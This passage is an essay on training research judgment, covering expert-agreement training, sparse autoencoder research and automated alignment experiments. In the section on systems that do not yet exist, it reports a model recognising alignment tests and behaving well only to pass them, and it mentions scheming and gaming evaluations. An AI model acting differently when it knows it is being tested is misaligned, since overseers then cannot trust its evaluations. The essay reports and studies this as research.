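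| Trainees | Training | Agreement with experts on the last scenario | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 fire officers | One day, led by Hintze | 86.9 points | 73.6 points for 15 officers without expert feedback |
| 29 Marines | About 3 hours on paper | 59% | 44% for 31 Marines without expert feedback |
| 30 soldiers | 47 minutes on a tablet | 58% | 48% for the same soldiers on the first scenario |

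The comparison groups for the fire officers and Marines worked through the same scenarios and gave reasons for their rankings, so the extra agreement didn't come just from thinking about the cases. For the Marines and soldiers, the percentage is how often someone's first choice matched the panel's. Each scenario had only three or four decision points, so the Marines' 15-point lead is about half a decision per scenario. Eight of the 29 Marines who got feedback agreed with the experts less at the end than at the start, as did 10 of the 30 soldiers.

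Klein and Borders report that the Marines with feedback did 28% better than those without, but the feedback group's 59% is 34% higher than the comparison group's 44%. The 28% fits the feedback group's own rise, from 46% on the first scenario to 59%. They also say they randomly assigned Marines at two bases, but everyone in the feedback group came from one base and about half the comparison group came from the other. Scores in the comparison group didn't differ significantly between bases, so this may not have mattered much. All the measurements came from a single session, so they don't show how long the effect lasted.

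### When agreement is the score

The ShadowBox trials show that people come to agree with experts after reading the experts' reasons. This is an improvement in judgment only if the experts are right. Suppose each decision has two options, one of them correct. If a trainee agrees with the experts a proportion *a* of the time, and the experts are right a proportion *e* of the time, the trainee's accuracy is

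*ae* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *e*),

provided that the trainee is equally likely to agree with the experts whether they are right or wrong. Say that training raises agreement from 50% to 80%. If the experts are right 80% of the time, the trainee's accuracy rises from 50% to 68%. If they are right half the time, it stays at 50%, and if they are right only 40% of the time, it falls to 44%. The agreement score rises by 30 points in all three cases.

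In the Marine study, which answers counted as right depended heavily on who was on the expert panel. Klein and Borders recruited eight experienced experts, then dropped five because their answers didn't fit the approach the training was meant to teach, which was to gain civilians' trust. The remaining three sometimes disagreed, and the researchers then counted the answer chosen by two of them as the right one.

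There was a reason to drop the five, who had extensive combat experience but little experience of working cooperatively with civilians. The researchers had also based the approach on interviews with 41 police officers and military personnel, chosen because peers and supervisors thought they were good with civilians. The trial didn't test whether trying to gain people's trust works better than intimidating them, though it may well. A panel of the five dropped experts might have drawn Marines towards its own view just as easily.

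Klein and Borders reply that ShadowBox doesn't claim there is one right answer. Trainees see minority views and are free to disagree, as long as they consider what the experts were thinking. This is a good defence of the exercise, since the nursing student could learn from the possibility that Mrs Hall had the wrong tablets even if she still ranked the options differently from the experts. But it doesn't justify the evaluation, which counted only whether trainees' first choice matched the panel's, so a Marine who understood the experts and had a better idea would have lost a point.

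They accept that it is uncertain how agreement translates into job performance. They wanted to test this next, and were trying to collect data on nurses moving from university into hospitals. They also suggest that a manager could give her own rankings and reasons so that her staff learn to predict what she would want, a use for which agreement is the right measure.

The same objection applies to Think Like a Commander, in which an officer gets no credit for noticing a danger that the panel missed. It applies less to Sherlock, because an electronic fault has a definite location. Experts supplied Sherlock's methods, but if a method keeps failing to find faults, everyone can see that it doesn't work.

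Teachers of medical imaging can also use known answers. A student learning to find tumours can practise on old mammograms from women whose biopsies have since settled the diagnosis. If she disagrees with a senior radiologist and the biopsy supports her, her answer counts as correct. Known answers matter most where the experts do badly. A student who learned to agree perfectly with the pathologists who couldn't predict cancer patients' survival would be no better at predicting it than they were.

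Comparing one's thinking with an expert's can also improve performance on questions with known answers. Klein and Borders describe a 1950 study by Bloom and Broder, who asked college students to think aloud during multiple-choice tests. Weak students skipped or guessed when they didn't know an answer, while successful ones ruled out options and used whatever related knowledge they had. The researchers let the weak students read records of how the successful ones had reasoned, without telling them what to change, and the weak students' scores went up.

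As with simulated births, a collection of hard cases doesn't show how common each problem is. Unless the course also includes ordinary cases, a technician who has just traced 34 obscure faults may look for another obscure fault when a cable is loose.

Developers could also test the experts before asking trainees to agree with them, by giving the panel old cases whose outcomes are known but hidden and keeping the experts who do well. After training, they would test trainees on new cases of the same kind and score them on the outcomes. Even a few dozen cases could reveal a panel no better than chance, though it would take many more to tell a good expert from a slightly better one.

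## The feedback alignment researchers get on their choices

Testing experts on old cases works only if someone knows how those cases turned out, and for many of the choices alignment researchers make, nobody knows yet. But research taste consists of several judgments, and some get much better feedback than others. The delays in this table are rough estimates.

| Judgment | Source of feedback | Usual delay | Validity of the feedback |
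|---|---|---|---|
| Is this result real? | Repeating the experiment, changing the data, trying a simpler method | Hours to weeks | High, if the researcher tries hard to break the result |
| Which experiment next? | Whether the experiment ruled out an explanation | Hours to days | Fairly high, but says nothing about experiments not run |
| Which approach? | Results on a practical task, compared with other approaches | Weeks to months | Moderate, and depends on the task |
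| Which problem? | Reviewers, mentors, whether other people use the work | Months to years | Low to moderate, since much of it is opinion |
| Will the method hold for more capable systems? | Tests on today's models, and eventually the systems themselves | Years, perhaps too late | Unknown in advance |

Researchers are most likely to get feedback on whether a result is real. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the sparse autoencoders described below, recounts how a team was repeatedly "tricked by promising results". Each time, the autoencoders' advantage disappeared once the team found a strong, simpler method to compare them with. Someone who goes through this several times in a year can learn which results to distrust.

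A researcher often learns within days whether an experiment was worth running, though she never sees what the experiments she rejected would have shown. An approach takes longer to judge because she has to build it first. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside AI models, say in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they aim to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working. They admit this is ambitious.

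Feedback on the choice of problem comes mostly from other people, who often disagree. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Mentors can be wrong too. Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* quotes the researcher Christian Szegedy, who thinks most of his mistakes came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected. Olah sees some truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since people who ignored good advice and failed are less likely to be asked for tips.

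### Sixty years of projects

Even perfectly valid feedback teaches slowly if there isn't much of it. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the projects she thinks of herself succeed more often than those her colleagues suggest. In fact, her own succeed 50% of the time and her colleagues' 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, she needs about

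(1.96 + 0.84)² × (.5 × .5 + .3 × .7) / (.5 − .3)² ≈ 90

projects of each kind. At three projects a year, all 180 would take 60 years. If she made a judgment every working day and learned the result at once, the same comparison would take 36 weeks, or under nine months. Kahneman and Klein's second condition, an adequate chance to learn, is therefore within reach for choosing experiments but not for choosing projects.

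She could do better by asking a mentor to rate ideas she hasn't tried, as Olah proposes. If the mentor's verdicts are right only 75% of the time, her own ideas will still seem good 50% of the time, but her colleagues' will seem good 40% instead of 30%. Because the gap is smaller, she needs about 384 verdicts on her own ideas and 384 on her colleagues'. At one verdict a working day, that takes three years instead of sixty.

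This works only if the mentor's mistakes are random. If he overrates fashionable topics, more ratings will just give her a more precise picture of what he likes.

### The bet on sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has described in unusual detail how it came to doubt one of its choices. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations, in which a single number usually reflects several concepts. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to represent each list using a few active features from a large set, and then to reconstruct the list from them. The features often seem to match concepts people can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

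Many researchers hoped that SAEs would eventually give them a complete and readable breakdown of what a model represents. An early Google DeepMind progress update listed the team's two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them.

The team spent much of 2024 on this work and measured progress mainly by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations using few features. This feedback was quick and objective, but nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be or what reducing it would make possible. The team later wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" and would have progressed much faster by testing SAEs on practical tasks.

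In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported such a test. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. Their task was to detect whether a user's prompt had a harmful purpose, even when the user had added a jailbreak, a trick for getting a model to comply. The final test used different prompts and jailbreaks from those in the training data.

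Smith and colleagues predicted that a classifier using only a few SAE features would still work well after the change, because it could fit fewer accidental patterns in the training data. They compared it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations.

- The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks.
- A classifier using one SAE feature couldn't even fit the training data.
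- A classifier using about 20 features fitted the training data and worked on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new ones.
- Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.
- A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE was apparently discarding useful information.

SAEs did help in one way, by exposing accidental patterns in the dataset, such as prompts from one source ending in brackets. The team removed these patterns before the comparison, which may have helped the linear probe.

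Smith and colleagues said this result alone would not have changed their direction, but other groups had also reported disappointing results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, matched several apparent successes of SAEs with simple methods. Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they clearly did better. The team lowered the priority of SAE research but did not call SAEs useless or rule out returning to them.

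### Whether the test was fair

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect SAE might not have won. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, a question that is not really about SAEs. He also thought interpretability researchers had shown poor judgment in choosing practical tasks. He argued that when an ordinary method beats SAEs, researchers should often become less optimistic about interpretability in general, not only about SAEs.

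Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that he had changed his mind because of several failed applications and known flaws in SAEs. He also thought the size of the gap mattered. Either the SAEs had failed to find the concept of harmful intent, or the model had no such concept.

Marks is right that one experiment can't separate these explanations, and Smith and colleagues say so too. But they were deciding how to spend the next year, and repeated failures to find a good use are relevant to that decision whatever the cause.

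Later work supports the criticism of the original measure of progress. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on artificial data with known features. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of those features. In real models, SAEs with partly random features or activation patterns matched fully trained ones on interpretability. An SAE can therefore score well on reconstruction and have features that look meaningful without finding the features the model uses.

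Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, defend a narrower use. They point out that the negative results come from tasks where researchers already know which concept they want to detect or control. SAEs may be more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for, such as what makes people click on a headline. A feature can be useful for this even if the model doesn't rely on it, because researchers can check directly whether it predicts clicks. Google DeepMind's team also came to see discovery as the main strength of SAEs.

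*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to the new policy of judging interpretability by practical tasks. It starts from the view that understanding neural networks is a slow, uncertain project whose benefits nobody can specify in advance. Early tests could indeed lead researchers to abandon such a project too soon. But a team that accepts no test until the final benefits arrive can't tell whether its work is succeeding slowly or failing.

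Starting SAE research may have been a good decision despite the outcome, because a project with a one-in-five chance of transforming a field can be an excellent bet even though it will usually fail. The team's regret about its methods is easier to justify, because the team could have tried practical tasks months earlier whether or not SAEs eventually succeeded.

### Reasons and partial results

If the team had recorded only that its SAE project failed, it would have learned little about what to do next. A yes-or-no verdict contains at most one bit of information and doesn't show whether the cause was a bad idea, a bug, an unsuitable task or bad luck. The separate results in the harmful-intent test were more useful because they suggested that the wrong training data was only part of the problem, that reconstruction was losing information, and that SAEs were good for inspecting datasets.

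Smith and colleagues had also explained why they expected the sparse classifier to do well. When it didn't, they became less confident in that argument. If they hadn't stated it, they could more easily have kept believing it and blamed the task.

Partial results also arrive faster. If a researcher does three projects a year and tests ten written predictions in each, she will have 180 results after six years. With one result per project, that would take 60 years. She learns less from these results than she would from 180 separate projects, because predictions in the same project tend to fail together. She also learns more about experiments and approaches than about problems, because all ten predictions can be right in a project whose question didn't matter.

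### Systems that do not exist yet

Predicting whether a method will work on more capable systems is the hardest of these judgments to learn. Researchers could test flight simulators by comparing them with real flying, but nobody has built the AI system that today's models would need to be compared with.

Even when such a system exists, its developers can't safely give it the chance to cause serious harm and watch what happens. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers must therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how far it applies to the system they care about. The paper describes both this assessment and the choice of which research directions deserve more resources as tasks without clear criteria, on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

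Other sciences have recovered from bad judgment by testing their ideas. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", but they abandoned the idea after experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment can't rely on this process, because a mistaken assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone noticed the mistake.

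Collecting more indirect evidence may help less than it seems. Suppose a company runs five tests, each with a 20% chance of passing a dangerous model. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five pass it is about 1 in 3,000. If they all fail together because, for example, the model recognises that it is being tested, the chance is still 20%. Bowkis and colleagues worry that researchers will misjudge such correlations even when each result is correct.

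Google DeepMind's interpretability team is more optimistic about what researchers can learn now. It argues current models already show many of the behaviours that matter, including signs of scheming, exploiting flaws in how they are scored, and acting differently during tests. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers then altered its activations to make it less aware of being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%.

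They did this with a steering vector, a direction in the activations found by comparing one pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did no better. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses the case to argue for checking interpretability methods on practical tasks with today's models. The case is good evidence for this view because the researchers found and partly fixed a real problem in a real model.

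The same case also supports Bowkis and colleagues, because a set of tests stopped measuring what it was supposed to once a more capable model arrived, and the result at first looked like a success. Google DeepMind's team accepts that future models will differ qualitatively from today's and that researchers can rarely study them directly. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much of what researchers learn from today's models will apply to future ones. Researchers can study something close to the real target when today's models already show a failure, but the evidence is much weaker for failures that depend on abilities these models lack, such as fooling someone who is inspecting their activations.

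Researchers can partly check their judgment by predicting which methods will still work on the next generation of models, then trying them when those models arrive. This could give feedback within months, and after several generations they would know how often their predictions had held. They still couldn't be sure that the change to the next generation would resemble earlier changes.

### What cheaper experiments change

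AI agents can now run some alignment experiments much faster than people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten failures in small language models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. The agents proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score on several benchmarks, and repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours. Methods that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions were disqualified.

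Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' winning score was the best of about 150 noisy ones.

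Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets did about equally well. Good taste in choosing a starting direction may matter less when someone can test 150 methods in two days, at least for problems that already have benchmarks.

The methods also reduced failures on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In an automated audit that simulated longer conversations, the methods improved almost every result. These checks make it unlikely that the agents merely learned the quirks of the original benchmarks. But when Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single benchmark, the gains did not generalise. When they required more novel methods, the benchmark scores were as good or better, while the audit results improved for power seeking and got worse for sycophancy.

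The value of this extra feedback depends on how well the benchmarks predict performance on future systems. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of three methods should score about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and the best of 150 about 2.6. If benchmark scores correlate at .30 with performance on a future system, the top scorer's expected advantage on that system is about 0.25 standard deviations when three methods are tested and 0.8 when 150 are. If the correlation is zero, testing more methods brings no benefit. Researchers can't find out what the correlation is by scoring more methods on the same benchmark.

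Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks are only proxies, and that some failures have no benchmark because nobody has seen them yet. They also expect feedback on harder failures to be slower, since these may appear only when a model works on something for days. Alignment research could then fall behind capabilities research, where success is easier to measure.

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents based on the same model on questions without such clear scores. The agents got the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, six days to work, and $3,000 each to run the model. The submissions' original authors then reviewed the results. The agents handled the engineering, and their initial ideas resembled the authors' own early ones, but the authors judged both of the agents' papers clear rejections, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

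Both agents dropped their more ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments, and one settled on a method after five hours of exploration, though it had planned 42. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, so lack of feedback wasn't the main problem. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither went back to look for a different approach, although both had spent less than half of their model budget when they finished.

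Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, led to similar problems, but newer models may do better. The study is still a warning that someone can receive frequent, largely correct criticism without learning when to abandon an idea.

Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. This could save a lot of time. It could also give human researchers less practice at the judgments on which they get quick and valid feedback, though they would still have to choose the problem and decide whether the results will hold for systems nobody has built.

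## Training research taste in alignment

Neel Nanda thinks people mostly learn research taste rather than being born with it. In his 2025 advice for new researchers, he defines taste more broadly than Chris Olah does, to cover any project decision with no obvious right answer, such as which odd result to follow up. He compares learning taste to training a neural network, which starts with poor guesses and needs a lot of data. Beginners get very little data on their choice of projects, so he advises them to begin with skills that give quick feedback, such as coding, running experiments and interpreting results. Meanwhile, they can rely on a mentor or an established research direction for the larger choices.

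Other people have suggested writing down predictions or practising on puzzles. None of them reports a controlled test of whether these methods improve research, so the evidence for each method comes mainly from studies of other kinds of work.

### Skills with known answers

Someone who follows Nanda's advice can at least find out whether she is improving. The closest evidence comes from the trials of Sherlock, which made Air Force technicians much better at finding difficult faults. A similar exercise for alignment researchers could use promising results that later proved misleading, such as the SAE results that disappeared after comparison with a simpler method. A teacher would mix these with results that held up and ask trainees which to believe. Working out why an experiment is misleading is quite like working out why a test station gives a wrong reading, but the Sherlock trials are not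 direct evidence that the exercise would work for alignment researchers.

It is less clear that practicing skills with quick feedback improves those with slow feedback. Nanda expects progress in one part of taste to help with the others, partly because they draw on the same knowledge. Someone who has seen many methods fail on new data, for example, should choose better projects as well as better experiments. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah similarly warns against looking for the perfect problem before doing any research, and suggests helping with someone else's project first. But a researcher can become very good at telling whether a result is real without learning to judge which questions matter.

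MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 people with about 100 alignment mentors in each cohort, provides a little data on this. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's data, reports that scores on a coding test predicted which applicants got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. The weak correlation may be partly due to restriction of range, since scores probably varied less among fellows than among all applicants. The result doesn't support the idea that better coders become better researchers, though it doesn't show that coding practice is useless either.

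One alignment researcher, who works mostly on mathematical theory, asked online how to apply deliberate practice to the job. Solving maths and physics problems seemed to fit best, but the researcher doubted that it was worth the time. The doubt seems reasonable because, although textbook problems exercise some of the same mathematics, someone else has already chosen the question and made sure it has an answer. Someone replied that the researcher could start from a detailed picture of the goal and work backwards to a step within reach. Choosing exercises this way should keep them closer to the researcher's own work.

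### Predicting a mentor's answer

Nanda thinks mentors are perhaps the fastest way to improve research taste. A researcher who can't decide between two experiments can predict which one her mentor will choose, and why, before she asks him. If she is wrong, she can find out what he considered that she hadn't, then explain his reasoning back in her own words to check that she has understood it. This takes the mentor little extra time, since he was going to answer the question anyway.

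It closely resembles ShadowBox, whose trials showed that people can learn within hours to agree with experts more often, but not that their decisions turn out better.

This gap matters more in a young field. Raymond Arnold, who works on the forum LessWrong and has put more effort than most into training judgment, points out in *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023) that the most respected alignment researchers still disagree about which parts of the problem are hard and what counts as progress. Suppose half the mentors in a field think a method will work on much more capable systems and the other half think it won't. Trainees will learn to predict a mentor who is wrong just as quickly as one who is right, and either way they will feel that their taste is improving. If they later become mentors, they will pass on what they learned. One side's view could then become more common because that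 side trained more students, without any new evidence.

Olah warns that researchers' taste depends heavily on their supervisors and collaborators. In one of his exercises, researchers find a neighbouring group with different taste, state its view as strongly as possible, and explain why they agree or disagree. In another, they ask where their own community has been wrong in the last few years. Sergey Gorbunov, whose suggestion Olah includes, goes further and tells students not to listen to established researchers at all, though he admits that this advice can be used against itself.

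A more practical safeguard is to consult mentors from different schools. If three mentors are each right about 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and make independent mistakes, the majority will be right about 78% of the time, compared with only 70% if they all learned from the same person and always agree. When mentors disagree, a trainee can also ask each of them what result would change their mind, and sometimes run that experiment.

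A training programme could also check its mentors by having them rate the same ideas separately. If two equally accurate mentors make unrelated mistakes and their ratings correlate at .30, each one's ratings correlate with the ideas' true quality at √.30, or about .55. High agreement would be harder to interpret, since mentors from the same school may make the same mistakes.

Some ratings can eventually be compared with results. Olah notes that a researcher who brainstorms regularly will have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one she tries, so other people will test some of the rest. She could record her own ratings and her mentor's, and check both whenever someone publishes a paper on one of the ideas. But failed projects are less likely to be published, so anyone who rates every idea highly will look better than they should. Nanda raises the same problem with learning from papers, though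 he still recommends predicting a paper's methods and results before reading on.

### Predictions about one's own research

Nanda also advises researchers to write down what they expect from an idea and why, then review what happened. He thinks people generally become confident in their intuitions long before those intuitions are any good.

The forecasting tournament gives this advice mixed support. An hour's teaching improved people's forecasts, but a season of practice with regular scores apparently didn't. So there is better evidence that written predictions measure judgment than that they improve it. Researchers may learn more than the forecasters did if they also work out why a prediction failed, but the tournament didn't test this.

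The choice of what to predict also matters. In *"Fractal Strategy" workshop report* (2024), Arnold says the easiest things to predict usually don't help him decide anything. He instead asks what he would see if his plan were failing, or if the alternative were much better. A researcher building an SAE classifier might predict whether a linear probe will do at least as well on new data, because if it does, she should probably use the probe. Arnold thinks most of the immediate benefit comes from finding such a question, not from putting a probability on the answer. A trial could test this by having half the participants write questions without giving probabilities.

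### Puzzles and invented feedback

Arnold claims more broadly that people can learn to think well even about problems with poor feedback, if they become good at inventing better feedback. He began with *Thinking Physics*, a collection of puzzles that need little mathematics. He worked on each puzzle until he was 95% sure of his answer, checked it, and then asked how he could have solved it better. He planned to move gradually towards exercises more like real research, and to work backwards from people's jobs to find skills worth practising.

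Arnold reports modest results. According to *Rationality Research Report* (2024), it took him 40 hours over two weeks to get noticeably better at the physics puzzles. He also tried planning exercises with three MATS fellows. The 2024 workshop report describes a four-day workshop that combined puzzles with work on participants' own plans. Nine people came, and two dropped out. Arnold thinks nobody made a major change to a long-term plan. Participants rated the workshop 5.5 out of 7 on average, where 4 meant about as worthwhile as what they would have done instead, and said they would have paid about $800 for it. These ratings measure satisfaction, without a comparison group, and don't show whether anyone's later plans were better.

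In *Skills from a year of Purposeful Rationality Practice* (2024), Arnold lists what he found most useful, including taking naps, asking what his goal is, and keeping at least three hypotheses in mind. Much of this advice is sensible, but the only evidence for it is his own experience.

The evidence on far transfer counts against using puzzles to train general thinking ability. Arnold can reply that he teaches strategies, and that people who learn a rule such as the law of large numbers do apply it to new problems. But people can use that rule to work out what to conclude from a small sample, whereas someone who follows the advice to think of three plans still has to decide which is best, and that decision may be the part that needs taste. A commenter on the 2024 research report similarly objects that methods such as breaking a skill into parts depend mostly on knowledge of the field, so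 practising the general method soon stops helping.

Another objection is that a focus on feedback could harm a science in its early stages. A commenter on Arnold's original proposal gives the example of Darwin, who boarded the *Beagle* believing species were permanent. It is hard to think of an exercise that would have prompted him to ask whether they changed. The commenter fears that researchers who want quick feedback will avoid confusing questions, or replace them too early with precise ones that miss the point.

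Arnold replied that he was proposing a way to train people, not a way to choose research. He also thinks alignment researchers already tend to move towards work with clear feedback, where progress is easier to show, and he wants to give them practice at other kinds of work. This is a fair answer about his aims, but a physics puzzle supplies the question, so it can't give people practice in finding one. Arnold agreed that such puzzles weren't enough, and said he would count the project as a failure if it hadn't produced much better exercises within six months.

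He has also considered training a general research taste that people could take from one field to another. Experts in several established fields would write questions about what to do in a particular situation and explain the principles they follow. Trainees would try to work out the answers and principles themselves, and learn which of their intuitions held up across fields. Arnold likes the idea but suspects it would take a very long time and might not work.

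Arnold's original proposal included a good design for a trial. A large group would solve difficult problems from several unrelated fields over a few months, each person in a random order, and a control group would skip the programme. If the training works, people who meet a given problem late in the programme should do better on it than people who meet it early. Arnold also wants other people to write test questions in fields he knows nothing about, so that he can't teach to the test, even by accident. A positive result would be direct evidence of transfer between kinds of puzzle, though not of transfer to research.

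Arnold has since put more weight on whether people use the skills in their jobs. He argues that a trial would show only what works on average, not whether the training is worthwhile for a particular person. That is true, but a researcher with three projects a year can't tell that from her own results either. A trial's average would probably be a better guide than her impression that she has improved.

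### What MATS measures

MATS collects more data on its fellows than most of these proposals have produced, but most of it concerns opinions, publications and jobs. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 68% of the alumni surveyed had published alignment work during or since the programme, and 49% said the programme had increased their research or technical skills. In the newer survey that the unsigned analysis covers, more alumni credited the programme with improving their skills (32) than with strengthening their CVs (30) or providing professional connections (24). Alumni chose whether to respond, and those doing well were probably more likely to do so. People who win a place on a competitive fellowship might have published without it.

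The programme's closest measure of judgment may be the score given to each fellow's research plan. In winter 2023–24, alumni graded the plans, and the median score was 76 out of 100, according to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. The unsigned analysis compares the plan scores of three cohorts with mentors' ratings and with whether the fellows went on to publish.

| Cohort | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Correlation with having published |
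|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | .23 | .08 |
| 8.0 | .11 | −.03 |
| 9.0 | .06 | .04 |

The analysis describes the correlations with mentors' ratings as decreasing, but with 72 to 98 fellows in each cohort, the decline could easily be due to chance. The correlations average about .13, with a 95% interval from about 0 to .25. If plan scores and mentors' ratings each correlated at .50 with true research ability, and their errors were unrelated, they would correlate with each other at .25. Therefore, either at least one of them probably correlates with research ability at less than .50, or they measure different things. Fellows are also a highly selected group, which lowers correlations.

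Mentors' ratings don't isolate taste either. Mentors score fellows on four dimensions, but a single factor accounts for 60% to 70% of the variance in the scores. The analysis attributes this to a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every score. If the four scores all correlate equally, these percentages imply correlations of about .47 to .60. Correlations of that size could also arise if good researchers tend to be good at several things.

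MATS uses a research-taste test in selecting fellows. The analysis recommends cutting it from two parts to one because the parts are redundant, but scores on the two parts can agree even if neither measures good judgment. Application scores also can't show what the programme teaches. To find out, MATS could give a second version of the test at the end, both to fellows and to similar applicants who didn't get a place. The test would still need answers that don't depend on its writers' opinions.

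### A possible trial

AI agents now make it feasible to produce such answers. The organisers of a trial could write 180 cases, each describing a research question and two methods, and have agents run both methods. Chen and colleagues' agents trained small models in about 30 minutes. At that speed, running each method three times in each case to reduce noise would take 540 hours of computing. The organisers would replace any case where the difference between the methods might be due to chance, and keep the results unpublished so nobody could look them up. In some cases, participants should predict which method did better on a larger model or a different kind of test, since alignment researchers most need to get these predictions right.

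The trial would recruit 110 people starting out in alignment research, slightly fewer than a MATS cohort, and randomly assign half of them to 20 hours of training over five weeks. In each of 60 cases, a trainee would choose a method, say how sure she was and give her reasons. She would then see the result and read explanations by two researchers from different schools of thought. The other half would spend the same number of hours discussing recent alignment papers with equally experienced teachers. This comparison would show whether the training is better than paper discussions, which a programme might run anyway.

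Both groups would take a test on 60 new cases at the end, and another on the remaining 60 six months later. A random half of each group would take the two tests in the opposite order, in case one was harder. The main result would be the percentage of correct choices after six months.

Suppose people without the training get 60% right on average, and their true accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Luck on a 60-case test adds variation of about 6.3 points, which makes the standard deviation of the scores about 8.1. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65%, the trial would need about 41 people in each group at the follow-up. Starting with 55 in each group allows for a quarter to drop out, though the organisers should try hard to test everyone.

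The organisers should also say in advance what would count as failure. With 41 people in each group, the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 points. If the trained group were ahead by one point or less after six months, the trial would rule out a 5-point benefit, and programmes should spend the 20 hours on something else.

A further check could show whether trainees had merely adopted their teachers' opinions. The researchers who write the explanations would answer the test cases themselves before seeing any results. If training increased trainees' agreement with the researchers as much on the cases the researchers got wrong as on the ones they got right, it would have taught the researchers' opinions rather than better judgment.

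Cases like these only test how well people choose between methods. To learn about how well they choose problems, the organisers could ask both groups to rank the same 20 proposed projects, then check two years later which projects had produced results that other researchers used. That outcome would partly reflect fashion, and with only 20 projects, luck could easily determine which group seemed to have better taste.
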